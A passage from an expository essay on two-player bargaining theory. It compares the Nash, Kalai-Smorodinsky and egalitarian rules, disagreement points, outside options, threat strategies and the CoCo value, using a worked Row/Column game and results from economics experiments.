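Column knows its role and gains nothing at (8,1). If Row could pay Column money, the players could produce the largest total and then share it, which is how the CoCo value begins. Without payments, whoever benefits from the lottery keeps the benefit.

### Removing outcomes that nobody chose

Suppose the service that supplies the shared random draw will not run any plan that gives Column more than 2.5 on average. Everything else, including the disagreement point, stays the same.

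| Rule | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5, 2.5) | (6, 2) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 3) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| Largest sum | (8, 1) | (8, 1) |

Only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives here. Its old choice is still available, but Column's largest possible gain has fallen from 3 to 1.5 while Row's is still 6. Row must now gain four times as much as Column, so the rule's new choice is (6,2). The egalitarian rule's choice also changes, but only because the ban removed the old one.

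Column loses half a unit because of a ban on outcomes that neither player was going to get. One can defend this by thinking of bargaining as an exchange of concessions. Before the ban, Row could give up its hope of 8 in return for Column giving up its hope of 4. After the ban, a deal at (5, 2.5) gives Column the most it could get and Row only half its possible gain, so Column has no higher hope to give up in return.

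The haggling model supports the Nash rule, because Column would never have asked for much more than 2.5. With a 1% chance of breakdown, Column would have asked for 2.51, so the ban makes almost no difference. Independence also makes the result less sensitive to how somebody draws up the list of options. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Column could improve its share by adding extreme outcomes that nobody expects to use, and Row could improve its own by getting Column's best outcomes removed.

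The Nash rule removes only some of these incentives. If Row could get the limit lowered to 2, the deal at (5, 2.5) would no longer be available and the Nash rule would also pick (6, 2). Under the egalitarian rule, Row has no such reason to remove options, because the first ban lowers its payoff by half a unit and a stricter one would lower it more.

But the egalitarian deal after the ban is wasteful, because Row gets 3.5 when it could get 5 without Column getting any less. To reach (3.5, 2.5), the programs would have to do something pointless, such as both defecting a quarter of the time. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) discusses a variant that avoids this by picking the efficient outcome at which the smaller of the two gains is as large as possible. It picks (4, 3) before the ban and (5, 2.5) after it, which removes the waste but means that Row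 now benefits from the ban.

People seem to prefer the variant. In one of Roth and Malouf's games, players bargained over their chances of winning $10 instead of $5. One player could have at most a 60% chance and the other at most 30%. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% for both. In a second game, the variant predicted 50% and 40%. Ten pairs chose that split, one chose 40% for both, four made other agreements and four failed to agree.

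### What equality means without a common scale

Multiplying Column's payoffs by a constant doesn't change Column's preferences, but it changes the outcomes that two of the rules pick. The table gives the results in the original units.

| Column's payoffs multiplied by | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2.5) | (4, 3) | (8, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) | every efficient deal ties |
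| 4 | (5, 2.5) | (6, 2) | (2, 4) |

Expressing Column's payoffs in larger numbers hurts Column under the egalitarian rule, because a small real improvement then counts as a large gain, but helps Column under the largest-sum rule, because its payoffs then count for more in the total. If the players could choose their own units, they would use small numbers under the egalitarian rule and large numbers under the largest-sum rule. Both rules therefore need an outside standard for measuring payoffs, such as dollars or hours of work.

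The Nash rule can give a different split when people's utilities change, even if each person still ranks the outcomes in the same order. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* notes this and questions the common textbook description of the rule as one that avoids comparing people. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If both value money linearly, they get $50 each. If the second person's utility is the square root of the money, the Nash rule gives that person only $33.33. Both still prefer more money to less, but the second dislikes risk. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same person $38.20. Someone who thinks attitudes to risk shouldn't affect a fair share can object to both rules.

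A common proposal is to put everyone on the same scale, for example by setting each player's worst payoff to 0 and best payoff to 1, and then pick the outcome with the largest total. Row's payoffs in the game run from 0 to 10 and Column's from 0 to 5, so the normalised total is x/10 + y/5. That equals 1 everywhere on the efficient line, so all the lotteries there tie. Measuring each player's gain from the disagreement point as a share of their best possible gain produces the same tie. After the ban on giving Column more than 2.5, this second version selects (5, 2.5), because Column's range has shrunk and each unit of its payoff counts for more. The ban therefore moves this rule to Column's best remaining outcome, whereas it moved the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule away from that outcome.

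Peitler nevertheless derives a rule of this kind by requiring that randomising over different actions leave players neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off. Only the relative utilitarian rule meets this requirement together with other standard conditions. Peitler finds that neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is rational in this sense.

Weighting the players' utilities by the slope of the frontier doesn't pick out a fair distribution. On the efficient line, Row gives up two units for each unit Column gains, which suggests weights of 1 for Row and 2 for Column. Every efficient lottery then has the same weighted sum, so the weights don't single one out. On a curved frontier, the weights differ from point to point. In the example of Alice and Bob, the Nash deal maximises the weighted total if Bob's utility counts 1.92 times as much as Alice's, and the egalitarian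 deal does so if it counts 2.03 times as much. Treutlein points out that one can find such weights for any efficient point, so the weights only reflect which point has already been chosen.

The weights still matter for carrying out a compromise. Treutlein proves that when each player's actions contribute separately to everybody's payoffs, and each player has a smooth range of options, all players must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities or they will waste some of the gains. Suppose Alice gives up 3 units of her own utility for each extra unit of Bob's, while Bob can shift utility between them one for one. If Alice gives Bob one unit less, she gains 3. Bob can then shift 2 units from Alice to himself, which leaves each of them one unit better off.

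Treutlein argues against finding the weights by normalising utilities. He mainly criticises variance normalisation, which scales the players' utilities so that they have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Supporters argue that this gives everyone equal influence. In Treutlein's example, the payoffs without a compromise are (0,0) and the other possible outcomes are (−3,−1), (−1,3) and (−4,2). The two players' utilities already have the same variance, so normalising them doesn't change their relative weight. The outcome with the largest sum is (−1,3), which leaves the first player worse off than without a compromise.

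The method does no better with Row and Column. If all four cells of the payoff table count equally, the standard deviation of Row's payoffs is 1.96 times that of Column's. Column's payoff therefore gets a weight of 1.96, just below the 2 at which all efficient lotteries tie, and the rule picks (10,0). Lowering Row's payoff for mutual cooperation, an outcome nobody would use, from 3 to 1 changes neither the efficient line nor the disagreement point. But it raises Column's weight to 2.06, so the rule picks (0,5) instead. Both results leave one player below the disagreement point.

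Requiring that each player get at least their disagreement payoff would prevent that loss, but the results would still be (8,1) and (2,4), each giving the entire gain to one player. Treutlein suspects, but doesn't prove, that every method that doesn't directly pick a point on the frontier has similar problems. His examples do show that a program shouldn't maximise a normalised sum without checking what each player would get without an agreement.

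### A fair lottery with an unlucky loser

Either Row or Column ends up with 0, whichever efficient lottery they choose. Nash accepted such results, writing that a fair bargain might be an agreement to decide by chance which of the two people gains.

The egalitarian deal gives the players equal expected gains, but Column has a 60% chance of getting its favourite outcome and Row only 40%. The Nash deal gives them equal chances but unequal expected gains. Neither deal makes the players equal after the draw. Mutual cooperation does, with 3 each for certain, but both players expect more from the 35% lottery, which gives (3.5, 3.25) on average. Requiring equality after the draw therefore means rejecting a lottery that both players prefer beforehand.

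In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a lottery to criticise Harsanyi's weighted sums. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Total utility may be the same whether one of them simply gets it or a coin decides, but Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the other person a fair chance. In the example, x + 2y is 10 both at (10,0) and for the even lottery, so a rule based only on that sum treats giving Row everything and tossing a coin as equally good.

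The philosopher John Broome replied that if unfair treatment matters, it should count as part of the outcome. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from never having had a chance, and can have a different utility. The same reasoning applies to a player who minds ending up with nothing while the other wins. Suppose this lowers the losing player's utility by one unit. The two outcomes in the lottery become (10,−1) and (−1,5), and the 35% lottery now gives expected utilities of (2.85, 2.90). Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which has become efficient. If the payoffs already include everything the players care about, as the theory assumes, no further adjustment is needed.

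If a coin toss was fairer than giving the prize to one person, the loser can ask for another toss on the same grounds. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat and refuses to toss it again, because the loser has already had a chance. Programs can likewise commit in advance to refusing a second draw. If Row's code accepted a second draw after every loss, Column would have no reason to accept the original odds.

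### How people divide the chance of winning

Roth and Malouf ran an experiment in 1979 in which the real money each player could expect to win depended on whether the pair chose equal chances or equal expected gains. Each pair divided a set of lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize. If the pair didn't agree in time, both got nothing.

Experimenters testing theories of bargaining usually don't know how much a player values a given sum, and this design solves that problem. Each player can only win the prize or get nothing. If we set the utility of winning to 1 and of getting nothing to 0, a player's expected utility equals its share of the tickets, regardless of how it values money. Changing the size of a prize only changes the units of utility, so under scale-invariant rules it should not affect how the players divide the tickets.

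Each player played four games in random order against different opponents. Players sat at isolated computer terminals and could exchange messages anonymously. In two games both prizes were $1. In the other two, the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second player's was $3.75. One game of each kind limited the second player to 60% of the tickets. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The table gives the first player's share of the tickets minus the second player's, in percentage points.

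| | $1 each | $1 each, with limit | $1.25 and $3.75 | $1.25 and $3.75, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule predicts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule predicts | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Equal expected money predicts | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Average when players knew both prizes | 0 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| Average when players knew only their own | 0 | −1.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

When players didn't know each other's prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally, as the Nash rule predicts. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets, though on average not enough to equalise the expected money. So the players were comparing gains in dollars, which is inconsistent with any scale-invariant rule. Individual results varied widely in the games where players knew both prizes, with standard deviations of about 19 and 22 points.

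The limit had little effect when the prizes were equal, so these results support independence of irrelevant alternatives over the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. An earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen, which Roth and Malouf review, had the same result. Ten pairs of students divided a dollar face to face, with one student in each pair limited to 60 cents, and all ten pairs split it evenly. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give the unrestricted student 62.5 cents. But an even split of a dollar is so obvious that people might choose it without following any general principle.

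Nydegger and Owen also asked ten pairs of students to divide 60 chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first student and 20 to the second, so that both got 40 cents. A scale-invariant rule would have given them 30 chips each.

The 1979 results left open why players with private prizes split the tickets evenly. They might have been following a scale-invariant rule like Nash's, or they might have been sharing out whatever they could both count. Roth and Malouf tested this in a new experiment with chips that the players could exchange for cash. In some games, the first player's chips plus twice the second player's could total at most 150, so each extra chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first. This gives the same kind of frontier as Row and Column's. Under the Nash rule, the players would get 75 and 37.5 chips, a difference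 of 37.5.

Players who knew only the value of their own chips mostly chose 50 and 50, equalising the number of chips even when the frontier meant that one of them gave up a lot by doing so. The average differences in these games ranged from 2 to about 7 chips. When the players knew that the second player's chips were worth three times as much, the average was much closer to equal money but usually did not reach it. Of the 41 efficient agreements in that condition, 37 lay between equal chips and equal money.

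People in these experiments therefore came closest to equal gains, measured in whatever units both of them could see. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, ran a follow-up experiment designed to separate the effects of what information was known and which bargainer knew it. Standard theory doesn't allow for such effects, because it assumes that a game's structure contains everything relevant to playing it rationally. Two programs that see the same payoff table could likewise choose different lotteries if only one of them also knows the numbers' dollar values.

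## What is the disagreement point when nobody has named one?

The rules in the previous section measured gains from (2,1) because Row and Column both expected to defect if they made no deal. Players often have no such shared expectation. One may be able to trade with somebody else, the two may quarrel for years before they settle, or each may know only the worst the other could do.

### Waiting, leaving and the guaranteed minimum

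Suppose a company and its workers can't agree on wages, so the workers strike. During the strike, each worker gets £100 a week in strike pay and the company loses sales. These are impasse payoffs, which last as long as the dispute stays open. A worker who takes a job elsewhere at £400 a week is using an outside option, which ends the dispute for that worker. The payoff a worker can guarantee is lower than either. If the company could get the strike pay stopped and persuade other employers not to hire strikers, the worker might have only £60 a week in state benefits. That amount corresponds to the worker's minimax value, the lowest payoff the company can force on the worker.

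A negotiator's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is the best course open to them if they don't reach a deal, such as continuing a strike, going to court or finding another partner. Negotiators often use the term, which comes from *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury. A negotiator should refuse any offer worse than their BATNA. This advice sets a minimum for each player, but it doesn't follow that players should measure their gains from that minimum.

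In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) use a bazaar to show when only the outside option matters. A buyer who can't agree on a price walks to the next shop and never deals with the first seller again, so each gets whatever they can find elsewhere. Esteban and Sákovics regard such cases as exceptions. Rival firms, neighbouring countries and people suing each other still affect one another after talks fail. Row and Column do too, because each player's payoff depends on what the other does when their programs don't match.

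### An action that Row would never use

Now give Row a third action, "harm", which pays (1,−1) whatever Column does.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 10, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row harms** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Defecting is still Row's best action whatever Column does, because harming gives Row only 1. Column's best reply is to defect too, so mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium. With (2,1) as the disagreement point, the Nash rule still gives (5, 2.5).

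The minimax values do change. Column can still do nothing worse to Row than defect, so Row's value stays at 2. But Row can now hold Column to −1 by harming, whatever Column does. If the players measure their gains from (2, −1), the Nash rule maximises (x − 2)(y + 1) on the line x + 2y = 10, which gives (7, 1.5). Row gains two units and Column loses one because of an action that Row would never choose for its own sake.

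The other rules from the previous section also move in Row's favour.

| Rule | From (2,1) | From (2,−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 2.5) | (7, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5, 2.5) | (6.44, 1.78) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 3) | (5.33, 2.33) |
| Largest sum | (8, 1) | (10, 0) |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules no longer give the same outcome, because the efficient line stops at (10,0), before Column's payoff falls to −1. Row can therefore gain at most 8 and Column at most 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player five ninths of their maximum gain.

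Minimax values still determine which deals are stable. When Row can harm Column, even (10,0) is a program equilibrium, because Column gets 0 there and Row's program can hold Column to −1 if Column submits any other program. This shows what Row could force Column to accept, but not what the players would get if they failed to agree.

### A disagreement point that cannot happen

No joint plan produces (2,−1). Column gets −1 when Row harms and at least 0 otherwise, so Column can average −1 only if Row harms every time, which gives Row 1 instead of 2.

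The two minimax values come from different hypothetical conflicts. In one, Column attacks by defecting and Row defends itself by defecting. In the other, Row attacks by harming. Row can't defect and harm at the same time, so the two results can't occur together. This problem didn't arise in the original game, where defecting is each player's best attack and best defence.

If Row actually harms Column, the payoffs are (1, −1), and the Nash rule applied from that point gives (6.5, 1.75). Using (2, −1) instead gives Row an extra half unit, because that point includes Column's loss from the harm but leaves out Row's.

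Bargaining theory usually explains the disagreement point as what the players expect without a deal. On that reading, if Row bargains from (2,−1), it is asking for compensation for giving up a position it could never have had. One could instead defend (2,−1) as a pair of separate floors, one for each player. The Nash formula works from any point, reachable or not, as long as some deal is better for both players. If players could discard payoff, (2,−1) would even be reachable, since both could defect and Column could discard two units.

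Esteban and Sákovics rule out an unreachable disagreement point by definition, because their theory requires the outcome of disagreement to be feasible. Piero Tedeschi's *Bargained-Correlated Equilibria*, a paper on bargaining over correlated plans, does use one. Two programs can carry out a deal calculated from such a point as easily as any other deal. But players who adopt an unreachable point need an argument that it is fair, because it isn't what would happen if they failed to agree.

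### Four ways to fix the point

The table applies the Nash rule to the game with harm, using four possible sources for the disagreement point. The second row assumes that past failures ended in mutual defection nine times out of ten and in harm once.

| Source of the disagreement point | Disagreement point | Nash deal |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without an agreement | (2, 1) | (5, 2.5) |
| Record of past failures | (1.9, 0.8) | (5.15, 2.425) |
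| Fallback actions in the programs, with Row's set to harm | (1, −1) | (6.5, 1.75) |
| Minimax values | (2, −1) | (7, 1.5) |

If the disagreement point is an equilibrium, neither player would want to change its part after talks failed. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues for using an equilibrium in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, because a fallback deserves to be taken seriously only if it is the player's best response when negotiations break down. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria, since players who can carry out a joint plan when they agree could presumably also do so when they don't. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is another correlated equilibrium.

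This works well for Row and Column because mutual defection is their only correlated equilibrium, even with harm available. It works less well in the custody dispute described earlier, where a parent who insists gets 3, a parent who yields gets 2, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. That game has three Nash equilibria. The first parent insists and the second yields, or the reverse, or each insists with probability 3/5 and expects 1.2. If the fallback is that the first parent insists, the payoffs are already (3,2) and there is nothing left to gain from a deal, so choosing the equilibrium settles the dispute. Diffractor admits having no principled way to choose. Esteban and Sákovics suggest taking each player's lowest payoff across the equilibria, which here gives (1.2, 1.2) and treats the parents alike.

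An equilibrium also depends on what the players want, so a player might gain by changing its own preferences before the talks. A reader raises this in the comments on Diffractor's post but doesn't give it much weight, since other disagreement points don't encourage honesty about preferences either. Suppose Row became slightly spiteful and got 2.5 from harming Column instead of 1. Row would then harm in equilibrium, the disagreement point would be (2.5, −1), and the Nash deal would be (7.25, 1.375). Row would get more from this deal than it originally would even with the minimax values as the disagreement point.

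Another reader proposes using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This keeps imaginary fights out of the calculation and means that the deal is better for both players than failing to agree. But players who always agree never find out what they avoided, so the reader suggests assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the observed results. Those results may still be misleading, because the pairs who fail to agree may be unusually hostile and have worse fights than Row and Column would have had.

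Programs can remove this uncertainty. A copy-checking program already contains an action for the case where the other program doesn't match. Each program can read the other's fallback action, so both can calculate the disagreement point, which is also what will happen if they fail to agree. But each player writes its own fallback and can choose it to influence the bargain, which makes it a threat. Row needs to threaten harm to deter Column from submitting a different program only if the deal gives Column less than 1. For any other deal, threatening to defect is enough.

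### Bargaining over the fallback

Players who dispute the fallback could bargain over it first. In the original game, Row prefers mutual defection as the fallback, which leads to a Nash deal of (5, 2.5), and Column prefers mutual cooperation, which leads to (3.5, 3.25). Both deals lie on the efficient line, so choosing between the fallbacks is the same conflict as choosing between the deals. To settle it with a bargaining rule, the players would have to know what happens if they can't agree on a fallback. If they bargain over that too, they need yet another fallback, and so on.

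A third reader of Diffractor's post hopes that each round of bargaining would narrow the range of fallbacks, until further calculation would take more effort than it was worth and a player would agree to let the other choose or to decide at random. If Row and Column toss a coin to choose between their two fallbacks, the disagreement point is (2.5, 2) and the Nash deal is (4.25, 2.875), halfway between the deals they wanted. But a player who expects a coin toss has a reason to propose an extreme fallback. If Row proposes (2,−1) instead of mutual defection, the Nash deal becomes (5.25, 2.375), which gives Row one unit more.

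Esteban and Sákovics describe a sequence of bargains that does come to an end. Two siblings have to divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they fight over it, the stronger sibling gets two euros, the weaker gets one, and seven are wasted, for example on lawyers' fees. Both can therefore accept a partial agreement that guarantees them two euros and one euro. A fight over the remaining seven would waste four and again give them two and one, so they can raise the guarantee to four and two. If they continue like this, the amount in dispute shrinks towards zero and they end up with 6⅔ and 3⅓ euros. The Nash rule, applied once from (2,1), would give them 5.5 and 4.5.

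The two results differ because the Nash rule uses the siblings' unequal strength only to set the starting point, then divides the other seven euros evenly. Esteban and Sákovics argue that unequal strength should also affect how the siblings divide the gains. When the frontier is a straight line and fighting always yields payoffs in the same proportions, their solution is a Nash rule with unequal exponents, in the ratio of the disagreement payoffs. The solution requires that a fight never destroys everything at stake and that breaking a partial agreement reopens the wider conflict.

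This approach needs more than a single disagreement point. The players must know how a fight would turn out for each smaller amount still in dispute, and Row and Column's payoff table doesn't include that. Suppose they guarantee each other (2, 1) and any later fight would give both the same fraction of what they could still gain. Repeated partial agreements then lead to (5, 2.5). If Row's fraction were always twice Column's, they would lead to (6, 2). Esteban and Sákovics offer this as a theory of which agreements people can reach given their power, and say that moral judgements apply to the conditions in which the bargaining began. Someone looking for a fair deal would still have to ask whether the stronger sibling's better lawyer should affect the outcome.

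### When leaving is an empty threat

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 to divide and Ben can get 2 elsewhere. One approach, known as splitting the difference, treats Ben's outside option as his disagreement payoff and divides the remaining 8 equally, so Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 6. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this approach naive. They analysed bargaining as a sequence of strategic choices and concluded that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the player would otherwise leave. Later work calls this result "deal-me-out".

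| Ben's outside option | Splitting the difference (Ann, Ben) | Outside-option principle (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 2 | (4, 6) | (5, 5) |
| 7 | (1.5, 8.5) | (3, 7) |

Suppose Ann and Ben take turns making offers, and both lose a little from each delay. If they are equally impatient and have no outside options, they divide the money about equally. An outside option worth 2 doesn't help Ben, because he would lose 3 by taking it instead of an offer of 5, so Ann can ignore his threat to walk away.

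If Ben's option is worth 7, Ann has to offer him 7 or he will leave, but she doesn't have to offer 8.5. Suppose each delay shrinks everything by 10%, including Ben's option. If Ben rejects 7 and stays, 9 will be left to divide in the next round. Ann won't accept less than 2.43 then, because she can get that by waiting one more round and offering Ben just enough to stop him leaving. So Ben would get at most 6.57 by holding out, which is less than the 7 he can accept now.

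The argument assumes that nobody has to leave. In the haggling model from the previous section, talks can break down by chance after any rejection. If a breakdown gives Ann nothing and sends Ben to his option worth 2, both must account for that risk in every offer. As the chance of breakdown shrinks, their deal approaches (4,6), the result of splitting the difference. So whether Ben's option belongs in the disagreement point depends on whether he could be forced to take it.

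Two programs that fail to match can't keep talking, so the payoffs from a mismatch belong in the disagreement point. An alternative that a player could take before submitting a program is an outside option instead. Suppose Row could leave the game and get 4, in which case Column would get 1. Splitting the difference from (4, 1) gives (6, 2). Under the outside option principle, the deal stays at (5, 2.5), because Row already gets 5 in the Nash deal with mutual defection as the disagreement point and wouldn't leave for 4. If Row could get 6 by leaving and Column would still get 1, the principle would give (6, 2) and splitting the difference would give (7, 1.5).

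Binmore and colleagues tested both predictions in a bargaining experiment, and the outside-option principle performed well against the conventional approach. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) tested the same two ideas where agreements weren't binding. They assumed that people are honest but are worse off when they have to resist temptation, and adapted each idea in two ways. Of the four resulting models, the best fit to behaviour in their experiment was a version of deal-me-out that limits how much temptation an agreement can create.

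Other results are less favourable to strategic theories of outside options. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the cost of delay, the chance of breakdown, the outside options and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargaining was often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But behaviour tended to move in the predicted direction, by between 48% and 88% of the predicted amount depending on the measure.

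The exact rules for leaving also affect the deal, so knowing that a player has an outside option isn't enough to predict it. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares "bazaars", where only the player who has just received an offer can leave, with "high-tech markets", where the player who made the offer can also leave if the other rejects it. In theory, a player in a high-tech market can't gain much by threatening to delay, because the other may leave before the next offer, so whoever makes the first offer should get much more than in a bazaar. Sloof's results agreed with this once he allowed for a significant share of participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

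### How far disagreement payoffs move real bargains

If both players value money linearly and split the difference, a player whose disagreement payoff rises by £1 should get 50p more from the deal, and the other should get 50p less. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) add the sizes of two effects on a player's share, that of its own disagreement payoff and that of the other player's. The predicted total is 1, and a total of 0 would mean that people ignore disagreement payoffs.

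In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, they drew each player's disagreement payoff at random from between 5% and 45% of the money. Some pairs played a demand game, in which both players name an amount at the same time and get it only if the two amounts fit within the total. Their combined response was about 40% of the prediction. Other pairs could exchange offers freely until a deadline, and their combined response was about 60% of the prediction. Risk aversion doesn't explain the shortfall, since the usual models of it predict a combined response of 1 or more.

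A player whose disagreement payoff is more than half the money would get less from an equal split than from no deal. In the 2017 paper, Anbarci and Feltovich tested what happens in such cases. They recruited 176 people, mostly students, at the University of Aberdeen and had each pair divide £10. Before bargaining, the players spent five minutes turning letters into numbers, and each correctly encoded word added 15p to their disagreement payoff. One player in each pair got shorter words and so usually earned a higher disagreement payoff. In 105 of the 440 pairings, that player's disagreement payoff was more than £5.

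Half the participants played the demand game. The other half had about two minutes to exchange offers and could send no other messages. Everyone bargained five times, and each player knew both disagreement payoffs.

| | Demand game | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agreed | 61.8% | 80.0% |
| Equal splits among agreements, neither payoff above £5 | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| Equal splits among agreements, one payoff above £5 | 5.3% | 7.7% |
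| Combined response in agreements, neither payoff above £5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Combined response in agreements, one payoff above £5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Equal splits were common when they cost nobody money, and very rare when they cost someone money. The bottom right cell is the only one where the response is close enough to 1 that the data can't rule out the full predicted effect. In the demand game, the stronger player's disagreement payoff was about £1.80 higher on average, but that player took only about 70p more in the agreements. With free exchange of offers, the stronger player's disagreement payoff was about £1.70 higher, and that player took about £1.20 more.

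Anbarci and Feltovich attribute much of this to the equal split being a focal point. A player in the demand game loses the whole deal if the two demands are incompatible, so it is safer to ask for half than to guess how much the other will concede. Programs submitted without prior discussion face the same risk. Giving players a second chance seems to help. In a 2007 experiment by Fischer and colleagues, each player submitted an ambitious demand and a more modest one that counted if the ambitious demands were incompatible. The combined response was 0.71 for the ambitious demands and 0.78 for the modest ones.

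The outside-option principle predicts equal splits whenever neither disagreement payoff exceeds £5. About half the agreements in those cases were equal, but the response of 0.68 with free exchange of offers is far from the 0 that the principle implies. The experiment isn't a clean test of the principle, though, because players lost nothing by waiting before the deadline, and those who ran out of time had to take their disagreement payoffs. Splitting the difference makes sense under those conditions.

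Anbarci and Feltovich expected people to make fuller use of an advantage they had earned. But in the demand game, when neither disagreement payoff exceeded half the money, players responded no more strongly to these payoffs than in the 2013 experiment, where chance set them. The two experiments also differed in other ways. A later working paper by Feltovich compared earned and assigned payoffs directly and found a small but significant increase in the response when players had earned them.

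Even a very large advantage may have little effect when people bargain in person. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one player could get roughly 80% of the money without a deal. Many pairs still split the money equally, which left that player with far less than they could have had alone. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement together. Anbarci and Feltovich suspect that this lack of anonymity affected the result.

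## Should a player's power to harm the other increase its share?

The best argument for rewarding a threat, such as Row's choice of "harm" as its fallback action, is that Row gives something up when it agrees. Some of the things Row could do alone would hurt Column a lot and Row only a little. Column benefits when Row gives these up, so Row can ask for something in return. Under a rule that ignores this, Row may get less than it could by bargaining hard, and it then has little reason to adopt the rule. It is also hard to exclude threats without excluding ordinary competition. For example, a shop that cuts its prices after merger talks fail hurts its rival, but few people would say that its ability to compete should not affect the terms of the merger.

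*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes the result of such a rule as the value of a game, which is an advance estimate of what each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to make threats.

### Choosing threats with the deal in mind

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to cases where threats matter. Each player first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if talks fail and may be a random choice among actions. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, to which the players apply the Nash rule. Knowing this, each player chooses the threat that leads to the best deal for itself, even if another action would serve it better after talks fail.

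Suppose carrying out the threats would give payoffs of a to Row and b to Column. On the efficient line x + 2y = 10, the Nash rule then gives Row 5 + (a − 2b)/2 and Column 2.5 − (a − 2b)/4. Row wants a − 2b as large as possible and Column wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum contest. The factor of 2 on b arises because Row gives up two units on the efficient line for each unit Column gains.

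The table gives a − 2b for each pair of threats, followed by the deal it leads to.

| | Column threatens to cooperate | Column threatens to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row threatens to cooperate** | −3, deal (3.5, 3.25) | −10, deal (0, 5) |
| **Row threatens to defect** | 10, deal (10, 0) | 0, deal (5, 2.5) |
| **Row threatens to harm** | 3, deal (6.5, 1.75) | 3, deal (6.5, 1.75) |

Column should threaten to defect, because this is never worse for it than threatening to cooperate. Row's best response is to threaten harm. The value of the contest is therefore 3, the threat point is (1, −1), and the deal is (6.5, 1.75). Without the harm action, the value is 0 and the deal is (5, 2.5).

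Unlike a calculation from minimax values, this method counts what Row would lose by carrying out the threat. Compared with mutual defection, harming Column would leave Row one unit worse off and Column two, and Column's two units count as four. The threat would still benefit Row if Row lost three units by carrying it out, but not if Row lost more than four.

Another advantage is that the contest always has a single value, so nobody has to choose among equilibria. The custody dispute has three equilibria, but under Nash's method both parents threaten to insist, which makes the disagreement point (0,0). They then agree on a coin toss that gives each 2.5 on average.

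In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) describes two ways to reach the variable-threat solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. Osborne and Pitchik study how colluding firms divide their profits in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*. They note that the variable-threat solution picks a unique outcome, whereas models in which firms punish each other for deviating usually allow many. But they question its non-cooperative foundation, objecting that the solution lacks a well-formulated non-cooperative analysis.

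Once talks have failed, Row would rather defect than carry out its threat, since harming Column gives it 1 instead of 2. Programs solve this problem because they run the fallback action automatically. But a program game doesn't force Column to apply the Nash rule from whatever point Row's threat produces. Column could submit a program that accepts only (5, 2.5).

### The CoCo value

Now suppose utility is transferable, meaning that the payoffs are amounts of money that both players value linearly and can pay to each other. The players can then get the largest total, 10, by having Row defect and Column cooperate, and divide the money however they like.

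Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, define the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, for such games. They split every cell of the payoff table into two parts. If the payoffs in a cell are A for Row and B for Column, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first part is a team game, in which both players always get the same payoff. The second is a zero-sum contest over which player gets more. The table shows both parts for Row and Column's game.

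| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 each, Row's advantage 0 | 2.5 each, Row's advantage −2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 5 each, Row's advantage 5 | 1.5 each, Row's advantage 0.5 |
| **Row harms** | 0 each, Row's advantage 1 | 0 each, Row's advantage 1 |

The CoCo value adds the best result of the team game to the value of the contest:

Row's CoCo value = ½ max(A + B) + value of the contest over (A − B)/2.

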